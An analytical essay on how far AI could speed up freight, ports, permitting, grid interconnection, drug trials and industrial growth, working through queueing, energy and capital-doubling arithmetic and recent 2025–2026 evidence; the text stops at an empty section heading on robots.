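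Ships have been spending longer in port even as ports buy more software. gCaptain's *Only One U.S. Port Makes Global Top 50* reports that the average time in port rose slightly in 2025. Kuehne+Nagel's *Global container ports strain as performance index shows turnaround times rising* attributes the rise to congestion, rerouting and labour shortages. The World Bank's *The Container Port Performance Index 2025*, the source of both reports, warns against attributing such changes to the ports themselves, since wars and droughts elsewhere make ships arrive in bunches. gCaptain's *Container Contagion* says the consistently good ports share data well and recover quickly. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from comparing ports rather than from an experiment.

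By May 2025 the tonnage passing through the Suez Canal was 70 percent below its 2023 level, according to eTrade for all (2025), because ships were avoiding the Red Sea even though their captains knew it was the shorter route. Sailing round Africa instead adds roughly 3,500 nautical miles between Shanghai and Rotterdam, or nine days at 16 knots. Because cargo travelled further, tonne-miles rose 6 percent in 2024, nearly three times as fast as the volume of trade.

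Wars also make sea trade harder to forecast. In September 2025 UNCTAD expected it to grow 0.5 percent that year. It grew 1.9 percent, according to allAfrica (2026), although revised data may explain some of the error. In *Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions* (2026), UNCTAD expects no growth this year, with simultaneous disruptions at Hormuz, the Red Sea, the Black Sea and the Panama Canal.

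Trucks in the European Union drive about a fifth of their kilometres empty, a little more than in the US survey. Better matching of trucks and loads can remove only some of this empty driving, because more freight often moves in one direction than in the other. If 100 loads go from a port to a city each week and only 70 come back, 30 of the 200 trips, or 15 percent, must be empty even with perfect matching. Cutting the empty share from 17 to 12 percent would lower the cost of each loaded mile by nearly 6 percent.

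### Driverless trucks, warehouse robots and routing software

In spring 2025 the US company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks, though an observer soon returned to the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Aurora aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has about three million heavy trucks, so meeting that target would make roughly one in 15,000 driverless.

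In the tomato example, the driver costs $598, including the empty miles. If sensors and remote supervision cost nothing, removing the driver would cut the freight bill by 32 percent, but the delivered price of the tomatoes by 8 percent. Deliveries could also be faster, because a driverless truck doesn't need to stop for rest. US law requires drivers to rest for 10 hours after 11 hours of driving, so a 1,000-mile trip at 60 miles an hour takes one person about 27 hours and a driverless truck about 17.

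Warehouse robots are much further along. Amazon deployed its millionth in 2025 and said a new AI model for directing them would cut their travel time by 10 percent. That would save on one part of handling. Handling was only 8 percent of the tomato bill, but it is a much larger share of the cost of mailing a toothbrush.

The record of older routing software suggests that dispatchers were already fairly good at planning routes. UPS finished introducing ORION, its route-planning system, to US drivers in 2016. The company put the savings at about 100 million miles and $300 million to $400 million a year, less than 1 percent of its revenue at the time. Newer AI has to improve on routes that such systems have already shortened. Matching trucks with loads may save more. Convoy, a US freight broker, said that bundling jobs so that each pickup was close to the last delivery cut the share of miles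 driven empty on those trips from 35 to 19 percent. Convoy still shut down in October 2023, during a slump in freight.

UNCTAD's 2025 maritime review describes AI that predicts port congestion, and autonomous ships that are only now moving from concept to prototype. Crews are a small part of the cost of a large ship, so removing them would save much less per tonne than removing truck drivers.

### The physical floor

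A truck on a flat road uses energy to flex its tyres and to push air aside:

energy per metre = c × m × g + ½ × d × A × v²

In this formula, m is the truck's mass, g is gravity (9.8), c measures the tyres' resistance, d is the density of air, A is the truck's frontal area adjusted for its shape, and v is its speed. For a 36-tonne truck at 90 km an hour, reasonable values (c = 0.0055, d = 1.2, A = 5.5 and v = 25) give about 1,940 joules per metre for the tyres and 2,060 for the air. With 20 tonnes of cargo, that is 0.2 megajoules per tonne-kilometre. A diesel engine uses about two and a half times that much energy, because most of the energy in the fuel is lost as heat.

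The 500-mile tomato trip takes about 900 kilowatt-hours of energy at the wheels. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $134, or 7 percent of the freight bill. Most of the bill pays for people, machines and time. The energy physically required is a small part of what trucking costs today, and better tyres, more aerodynamic trucks and railways can reduce it further.

Going slower also saves energy. At 65 km an hour the same truck uses 25 percent less, but the trip takes 38 percent longer. Firms now hurry partly because they pay drivers by the mile or hour. Without drivers, firms might save money by letting trucks with cargo that isn't urgent run slowly overnight, so automation could make some freight slower as well as cheaper.

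Safe speed depends on stopping distance, and quicker reactions help only a little. Suppose a truck travelling at 90 km an hour brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A driver who takes a second to react needs about 88 metres to stop, including 63 metres of braking. A computer that reacts in a fifth of a second could stop in the same distance from 103 km an hour. The faster reaction allows about 14 percent more speed, which raises air resistance by 31 percent.

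Loading is harder to speed up because each crane lifts only one or two boxes at a time. In UNCTAD's data for 2024, port calls with more than 6,000 container moves took 0.4 minutes per move in China and 0.8 in the United States. At those rates, a call with 6,000 moves lasts 40 hours in China and 80 in the United States, not counting the wait for a berth. Existing equipment can therefore do the job in 40 hours, but cutting the time much further would take more or faster cranes, and only so many fit along the side of a ship.

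## Permits, borders and labour agreements

A port that wants faster cranes needs permission as well as money. On the US East and Gulf coasts, it must also satisfy the dockworkers' union, whose contract bans fully automated equipment until 2030. Institutional delays like these have five parts, and AI can shorten some far more than others.

| Part of the delay | What AI can shorten | What remains |
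|---|---|---|
| Preparing papers | Searching, drafting, filling in forms | Field surveys, and a person who signs and is liable for errors |
| Waiting in a queue | The time staff spend on each case | Limits on staff, and any extra applications |
| Official review | Checking, modelling, summarising | An official who decides and answers for the decision |
| Objections and lawsuits | Sorting comments, legal research | Hearings, and time for opponents to read and reply |
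| Waiting periods fixed by law | Nothing | The whole period, until lawmakers change it |

A small improvement can help most with the queue. Suppose an office can decide μ cases a year and λ cases arrive, both at random intervals. In the simplest queueing model,

average time from filing to decision = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

An office that can decide 100 cases a year and receives 99 takes an average of a year to decide each case. If software lets the same staff decide 110, the average falls to 33 days. Real offices don't follow this calculation exactly, but their delays also rise steeply as the number of cases approaches what the staff can handle.

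### Connecting power plants to the grid

Before a large power plant can connect to the US grid, the grid operator must study how the plant would affect the network. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that these studies establish what new equipment the grid needs and who pays for it. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement and can build.

The laboratory's latest figures, from July 2026, show 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of generation and storage waiting to connect, according to the American Public Power Association. That is roughly one and a half times the capacity of the country's existing power plants. In 2025 the median project took well over three years to go from request to agreement, and more than five to start operating. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and 13 percent was running.

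Withdrawals delay the remaining projects. If three projects share a $60 million line upgrade, each owes $20 million. When one drops out, the grid operator has to redo the study and the other two owe $30 million each, which may lead another to withdraw. Software can speed up the new study, and many grid operators are adopting automation and AI for this, but it cannot make a developer commit to a project.

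Recent reforms therefore charge developers more to hold a place in the queue and require grid operators to study projects in groups. In June, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* that the trade group Advanced Energy United saw no evidence yet of faster processing. Newer data in Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) are more encouraging. Plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those completed in 2025. Projects that withdrew had spent 21 months in the queue, down from 35. The drop for withdrawn projects is better evidence for the reforms, because most of the plants now starting up entered the queue long before the rules changed.

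The length of the queue is a poor guide to progress. At PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, the queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). But PJM had closed the queue to new requests in 2022 and later cancelled old requests whose developers did not reapply. After the queue reopened, 715 projects totalling more than 200 GW qualified for study.

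Differences in rules seem to matter more than differences in computing power. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* attributes the shorter timelines in Texas partly to the state's exemption from federal interconnection procedures. Texas lets a plant connect before anyone reinforces distant lines, and cuts the plant's output when those lines are full. Investors accept the risk of reduced output in return for an earlier start. Faster simulations would not give developers in New York the same option.

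Projects also face delays after they are approved. In October 2026 PJM approved 2.1 GW of projects through a fast track and expected them to be running by mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*). Even a fast-tracked project can therefore need more than two years for construction and for obtaining scarce equipment. More than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries can already connect to PJM's grid (Canary Media, *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*), but developers still have to build these projects.

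### Environmental review and AI drafting tools

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to prepare a "detailed statement", known as an environmental impact statement, before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies put 91 percent of energy-related actions in categories that skip the longer reviews (Zapatka, *NEPA by the Numbers*, 2026). Full environmental impact statements make up about 1 percent of all reviews (White House, *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting*, 2025), but they cover many of the largest mines, pipelines and transmission lines.

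Agencies took a median of 2.2 years to complete the environmental impact statements they finished in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). An outgoing administration was reporting on its own record, but the drop is large and came before current AI tools were in use. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

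The best-known AI tool is PermitAI, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has been developing since 2023. It can search old reviews, process public comments and draft sections of new documents, according to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up*. In June, PNNL (2026) reported "promising results" from AI agents that drafted parts of impact statements, and added that the systems still need human oversight. Private firms have also launched tools for public engagement, according to *With Hill Talks In Limbo, Groups Step Up Efforts To Use AI* (2025). Good results in drafting do not prove that reviews end sooner, because some fieldwork, such as counting nesting birds, must still wait for the right season.

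Suppose writing takes 8 months of a 26-month review and AI cuts that to 2 months. The review then takes 20 months, almost a quarter less. But opponents can sue, and a court that finds a gap in the review can send the agency back to fill it. If hasty writing raises the chance of a two-year court delay by 25 percentage points, the expected delay rises by six months, which cancels the time saved.

Some evidence supports this trade-off. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits. That is only a correlation, and logging on public land would probably attract lawsuits however long the paperwork took. A recent case shows the mechanism more clearly. Officials approved the first data centre on federal land, in Nevada, by reusing a review of a solar plant. An Interior Department appeals board put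 the approval on hold because environmental groups were likely to show that reusing the review broke the law, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. Software that finds old reviews quickly will make such shortcuts more tempting.

An agency's use of AI could itself become grounds for a legal challenge. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former officials' warning that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI's help. An agency has to show that it considered the evidence, and a judge may doubt this if nobody at the agency read the document closely.

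Waiting periods fixed by law were a smaller part of the 26-month total. Until 2025, federal regulations required agencies to give the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft and to wait 30 days between the final statement and a decision, which together took at least two and a half months. The government has since withdrawn those regulations, a change that did not require AI.

### Customs and the dockworkers' contract

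Computers shortened border paperwork long ago. Singapore's TradeNet system, which began in 1989, processes most declarations within about ten minutes. Many other countries still require importers to satisfy several agencies separately. An AI system could fill in all the forms at once, but it could not make one agency accept another's inspection.

Better targeting would save time mainly where officers open a lot of containers. If they open 5 percent and each inspection takes four days, the average delay is 0.2 days per container, and halving inspections saves 0.1 days. If they open half of all containers, halving inspections saves a full day per container. But an officer who would take the blame for a missed drug shipment has reason to keep opening containers, even those the software rates as low-risk.

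US customs also shows how rules can let goods move before a slow decision is final. An importer posts a bond, which guarantees payment, and can usually collect the goods long before customs settles the final duty, which typically happens about 314 days after entry. Other waiting periods overlap with time the goods would spend waiting anyway. Carriers must send US customs the details of a container 24 hours before loading it abroad, which adds little delay if the container is already sitting on the dock.

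Labour agreements can restrict automation without any decision by an official. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. The contract that followed raises wages by 62 percent over six years. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment, and allows employers to introduce semi-automated equipment only with agreed staffing and protections for workers.

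US ports take about twice as long as Chinese ones to load each container, but this contract's ban on automation may explain little of the gap. West Coast ports, whose contract allows automation, are not known for speed either. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated terminals had 15 to 35 percent lower operating costs than conventional ones but were 7 to 15 percent less productive. If handling costs $400 a container and automation would save a quarter of that, the ban adds only $100 to the cost of shipping cargo worth perhaps $50,000, or 0.2 percent of its value. Much of that $100 is income for dockworkers. The cost could grow if better robots made automated ports much faster and the next contract kept the ban.

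Employers can also pay for a union's consent to automation. In 1960 West Coast employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and in return the dockworkers' union gave them much more freedom to introduce new machinery. AI can estimate what such a deal would be worth to each side, but union members still have to vote for it.

### Why drug trials take years

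A new drug goes through three phases of human trials, which test its safety, then its promise in a small group of patients, then its benefits in a larger one. The trade group BIO put the average time from the first phase to US approval at 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years |
| Official review | 1.3 years |

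Official review accounts for only 12 percent of the total time it takes to develop a drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved every application immediately, development would still take more than nine years. Part of that time is spent preparing trials, recruiting patients and negotiating with hospitals, all of which AI can help with, and the rest is spent waiting to see what happens to the patients.

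The wait depends on how well the drug works. Suppose a trial compares heart attacks in treated and untreated patients, in groups of equal size. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual standard of proof,

heart attacks needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln r)²

where ln is the natural logarithm and r is the rate of heart attacks among treated patients divided by the rate among the others. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks (r = 0.75) needs about 510 of them in the trial. With 10,000 patients and an untreated rate of 2 percent a year, that takes 2.9 years. A drug that prevents half needs only 87, which takes seven months.

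Amodei similarly argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. If AI designs better drugs, trials could become shorter without changing the rules. In BIO's data, only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered trials reached the market, so avoiding failures would also free hospitals and volunteers for better candidates.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 patients. If the harm takes five years to appear, they also have to follow those patients for five years. A computer model of the body might one day predict such harms, but its developers would have to check it against real patients before anyone based decisions on it.

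### When AI writes the applications and the objections

AI also makes it easier to create work for officials. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, quotes the journalist Callum Williams's prediction that GPT-4 would let opponents of a building produce a well-written 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which someone would then have to answer.

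People have begun to file more objections and applications now that AI makes them easier to write. In 2025 a British service called Objector started using AI to find grounds for opposing planning applications and to draft the letters, for £45. Applicants use AI too. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead scientist to six applications a year from September 2025, after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. There is still little evidence that the extra filings have lengthened reviews.

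The queueing formula suggests that a rise in applications could undo most of the reduction in waiting time. When software raised the office's capacity from 100 cases a year to 110, the average wait fell from a year to 33 days. If applications also rise by 10 percent, from 99 a year to about 109, the wait climbs back to 11 months. The office then decides about 10 more cases a year, but each applicant waits almost as long as before the software.

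Objections burden the office more than applications do, because officials have to answer the substance of each one and a court may ask about any they missed. Software can group a thousand copies of one letter. It can also summarise a thousand different letters written by AI, but an official who relies on the summary takes a legal risk. Agencies will probably limit filings instead, as the National Institutes of Health did with its cap and grid operators did with larger deposits. Deposits deter small developers as well as speculators, and a fee for objecting would silence some of the people whose views the procedure is meant to collect.

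### What the delays protect

Some of these delays are useful. Grid studies keep a new plant from overloading shared lines and stop its owner from passing the costs on to neighbours. Environmental review lets people who live beside a proposed mine object before digging starts. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere, but in very few in the United States.

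GDP falls when a factory opens a year late, but it includes little of the benefit when officials stop the factory from poisoning a river. A forecast that counts all institutional delay as lost output therefore overstates what people would gain from removing the delay.

But even when a rule has a good purpose, complying with it can take longer than that purpose requires. Zapatka found that agencies rarely use reviews that build on an earlier, broader one, although these tend to be faster. One way to judge a delay is by whether it produces information or consent that somebody needs, as two years of watching patients for side effects does. When an application sits unread for a year, AI could remove much of that wait without weakening any protection.

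### Whether institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that institutions limit the speed of AI's effects. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and people's adoption of them. Methods can improve quickly in a laboratory, but products for risky work improve only through use in the real world, and safety limits how much each round of use can expand on the last. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement because their mistakes can kill people.

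Organisations also have to change how they work, as factory owners did when they rearranged whole buildings around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They add that societies probably will not, and should not, let experiments on people expand as fast as AI developers might like.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a more political argument, that forecasters who expect growth to overcome regulation are implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. The delays in this section give the argument some support. If the economy grew 30 percent a year, it would be 1.8 times as large by the time officials finished a typical impact statement, and 3.5 times as large by the time a typical power plant got from the queue into operation. Either the procedures would change radically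 or growth would slow.

The Gradient's essay adds that people often decline to use technology they already have. Train drivers in London still earn about twice the national median wage, although equipment that could replace them has existed for decades.

AI progress has made parts of these arguments out of date. The Gradient essay expressed doubt that developers could train much larger models, noted that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, and quoted a claim that the industry had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and driverless taxis and trucks now carry passengers and freight. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very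 rapidly.

These advances weaken the claim that AI cannot do the work more than the claim that somebody must agree to let it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor thought then that this would hold even if AI began improving itself. Narayanan was more cautious in a 2026 talk, defending the framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as self-improving AI. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption would not make AI normal. That may be true, but permit requirements can delay even an extraordinary technology.

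### How quickly rules can change

The most direct reply is that people can change these rules. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land for half a century, and The Gradient's essay cited the ban as a barrier that no invention could overcome. In June 2025 the president ordered regulators to repeal it. The same year, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in environmental cases. Voters and investors would also have far more reason to push for such changes as the economy's potential grows, because a two-year delay forgoes a much larger share of output in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one.

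Changing the rules is itself slow, however, because people disagree about what the rules should protect. AI could draft a compromise in an afternoon, but legislators would still have to agree to it. A Senate bill from autumn 2026 would give opponents 150 days to sue over an environmental review instead of six years, and would set enforceable deadlines for agencies. In a critical memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) concedes that 150 days is enough for anyone who took part in the review, but objects mainly that the bill would stop the government from ever tightening a project's permits. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, welcomes the bill's grid reforms but not its changes to environmental law, and describes the bill as the result of years of negotiation. The bill still faces "a long, difficult path to becoming law", according to Law360's *4 Key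 Takeaways From The Senate Permitting Legislation*.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this reply. They complain that people who identify a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, tend to end the discussion there rather than ask how to make trials faster. The two sides therefore differ mostly over how long reform takes.

Competition between countries could speed up permitting. Slides from the Department of Energy show that the US government's plan to promote AI permitting tools across its agencies is titled "Winning the Race". China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, almost nine times as much as the United States. The gap embarrasses American officials, although permits explain only part of it. Competition works best on activities that can move. Australia lets many early drug trials start with an ethics committee's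 approval and no full review by the national regulator, and foreign companies take their trials there. Competition does less for electricity supply, because a household in Ohio can't buy its power from a grid in Texas that has a shorter queue for connecting new plants.

Emergencies are the best evidence that delays can shrink. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid vaccine on 27 July 2020 and reported final results on 18 November. They applied for emergency authorisation two days later, and the FDA granted it after 21 days, whereas reviewing an ordinary new drug takes about a year. The companies overlapped trial phases, and both they and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. This removed the pauses in which a company normally decides whether to risk more money.

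Widespread infection also shortened the trial. It had about 44,000 volunteers and needed roughly 160 cases of Covid. It recorded 170, of which 162 were in the placebo group. With a tenth as much virus circulating, reaching that many cases would have taken years. The FDA required a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, even though thousands of people were dying every week.

Other emergencies follow the same pattern. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany exempted new gas import terminals from some environmental assessments and opened the first within a year. In 2023 Pennsylvania reopened a collapsed stretch of the I-95 motorway in 12 days. In each case nearly everyone agreed on the goal, and officials could drop other work to concentrate on it.

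That second condition limits how widely emergency methods can be used. PJM's fast track approved 2.1 GW in October 2026 while more than 200 GW waited in the ordinary process. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year and could not have sped up all 50 by pulling staff from other reviews. AI could ease this limit by giving every application the attention that only a few receive now, provided that enough officials are willing to sign the results.

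## How fast machines and factories could multiply

Much of the friction in food, freight and power comes from equipment that nobody has built yet. A power developer with a signed permit still needs a turbine, and a food trader who knows tomorrow's prices still needs a refrigerated truck. If robots could build this equipment, along with more robots and the factories that make them, the shortage would last only as long as the machines took to multiply.

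### The arithmetic of copying

If machines do all the work, output grows as fast as the stock of buildings, machines and vehicles. That stock grows by whatever the economy invests, less what wears out, so

growth = share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of yearly output − depreciation

If an economy invests 20 percent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 times its yearly output, and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year, it grows by 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year.

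Automation would remove the limit set by a scarce workforce, but it would not by itself make growth fast. The economy could grow 30 percent a year, for example, if it invested half its output and needed capital worth only 1.43 times yearly output (0.50 ÷ 1.43 − 0.05 = 0.30, where 0.05 is the yearly depreciation rate).

| Share of output invested | Capital 3.5 times output | 2.5 times | 1.43 times | Equal to output |
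|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 80% | 18% | 27% | 51% | 75% |

Investing half of output would be unusual but plausible, since China has invested around 40 percent for about two decades. Cutting capital from 2.5 to 1.43 times output means getting 1.75 times as much output from the same capital. A factory staffed by robots could presumably do that by operating 140 hours a week instead of 80. But longer hours can't raise the output of houses, which are a large part of the capital stock, so the economy would also have to build more factories relative to homes.

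The formula assumes that capital bought this year is working next year. If construction takes a year longer, growth in the fast example falls from 30 percent to 23 percent, while growth in the slow example falls only from 3 percent to 2.8 percent. Building delays that have little effect on growth now would therefore slow explosive growth considerably.

### Estimates of the shortest doubling time

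MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this kind of growth an industrial explosion and expect output to double every few years, or even every few months. In their toy example, a set of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every 2.5 years. This is 32 percent growth a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth.

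They get a faster figure from the price of robots. A $100,000 robot that does a $50,000-a-year job, working five times as many hours as a person, earns $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it pays for itself in under six months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a similar calculation for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, and finds that it pays for itself in six weeks.

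These payback times depend on today's wages. As robots multiplied, they would compete with one another, the price of their work would fall, and each new robot would take longer to earn back its cost. A six-week payback is a good reason to expect investors to want robots, but it is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could make them.

Binder's main estimate avoids this problem by starting from what industries use. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then finds the mix of industries that reproduces itself fastest, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised. With the production methods of 2017, this economy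 doubles about once a year if it reinvests everything, or every 20 months if it reinvests half.

The copying formula gives nearly the same answer. With 5 percent depreciation and full reinvestment, doubling every year requires capital worth 0.95 times output. Reinvesting half then gives growth of 48 percent, which doubles output in 21 months. So the estimate depends on an economy that needs far less capital per unit of output than today's. It would consist mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction, with few of the houses, shops and offices that tie up capital today. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a series Binder has published on LessWrong, considers further savings, such as removing equipment that exists only for human workers and putting up cheaper, shorter-lived buildings.

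Binder measures physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because the prices of the goods the machines made would collapse. Doubling the output of steel and machinery might therefore raise world GDP by much less than 100 percent.

### Starting from the present economy

The yearly doubling describes an economy that has already reorganised. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long the reorganisation would take if a planner kept consumption at or above today's level and put the rest of output into growth. In this scenario, machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy is the slowest essential sector to grow, because the economy already uses a lot of it and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size.

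If the planner invests half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Growth averages 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. So even with full automation from the first day, growth in this model averages well below 30 percent a year for the first four years. Investing more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, since people are using most of those buildings.

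In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about twelve years even if investors divert only 0.1 percent of GDP into a separate economy of robots and factories that reinvests everything it makes. Diverting 13 percent, roughly the share the United States now spends on physical capital, shortens that to about five years.

Binder also responds to the weak-links argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, this depends on how easily people can change jobs. At one doubling a year, a 20-fold expansion would take just over four years, and Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

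The Effective Altruism Forum's introduction to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the tables can show that no known shortage of steel or machinery rules out a doubling in a year or two, but they contain no evidence about when robots will be able to do the work.

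### Energy payback

An energy system has to produce the energy that went into making it before it can pay for a copy of itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Continuous growth cannot be faster than

growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

so the energy supply takes at least 0.69 payback times to double. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, an electric power industry built from today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to repay everything that went into it, more than any other industry in the tables. Its output could not double in less than 1.1 years. The economy as a whole would take about 17 months, compared with 7 if it kept burning fossil fuels.

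Binder then designs the fastest-growing solar power system that known physics seems to allow. Most of the material in a panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, a panel would need to last only about a year, so it could be mostly thin film. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, this system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. With the factories included as well, it could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on perovskite solar cells that nobody yet makes at large scale, and Binder accepts that more complicated products, such as chips and robots, may take longer to copy than panels.

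MacAskill and Moorhouse support their faster figures with biology. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their mass in under a week. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calls such comparisons weak evidence because nobody knows whether they apply to machines. Epoch AI gives no doubling time of its own. It argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It could name only one public attempt to work this out with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's solar design.

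| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | Automated factories | 2.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robot earnings | Robots | Under 6 months |
| Binder, everything reinvested | Physical output | About 1 year |
| Binder, half reinvested | Physical output | 20 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | Energy output, from today's economy | 4–5 years, then about half that |
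| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* | A minimal solar power system | 10 days to a month |

The estimates also differ on building time. MacAskill and Moorhouse use one to three years for power plants and advanced factories, excluding time for permits. Binder's 4.3-year figure assumes that robots working day and night could finish a large building in about six months, which is the best that builders manage now. If all new capital took a year to come into use, the first doubling would take 5.5 to 7 years, depending on how much the economy saved.

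### Shortages in 2026

The market for memory chips is a fair test of how quickly an industry can grow when demand far exceeds supply. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of a standard memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 because AI data centres were buying most of the supply. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said it had contracts for chips but could not get enough. Chen does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028.

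A fivefold rise in memory prices has so far produced little extra supply. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that the manufacturer Micron has already committed most of next year's output. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect the leading makers' shipments of DRAM, the main type of working memory, to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. New plants will not produce in volume until late 2027 or 2028.

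Some of the delay is physical, because a chip plant takes years to build and equip, but manufacturers also hesitate for fear of building too much. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that investors were already worrying about oversupply. In October, SK Hynix, another large manufacturer, said the shortage would last until 2030. These outlooks are hard to reconcile, and a company that guesses wrong can fail, as the German memory maker Qimonda did in 2009. Binder's planner does not face this risk, because it knows what the economy will need.

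A long building time does not cap growth if firms start early enough, but the faster an industry grows, the more capacity firms must pay for before they know whether customers will want it. Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build. If the industry grows 3 percent a year, it needs plants under construction equal to 9 percent of its existing capacity. At 30 percent growth it needs 120 percent (1.3³ − 1), and if it doubles every year it needs seven times its existing capacity.

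Power equipment has similar queues. At the end of 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 GW of gas turbines. It planned to raise its output to 20 GW a year, and even at that rate the queue would take about four years to clear. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. Transformer makers need a special steel that few mills produce and skilled workers to wind the coils.

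Binder's tables can easily miss such shortages. The 71-industry version, which gives the 4.3-year estimate, groups transformers with washing machines and memory chips with other electronics. In effect, it treats a washing-machine factory as able to start making transformers without delay. The version with about 400 industries is better, but it could still miss a shortage of one type of steel that is grouped into a larger category. The real first doubling would therefore probably take longer than 4.3 years, unless companies had already removed the worst shortages during the present boom.

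### What robots can do so far

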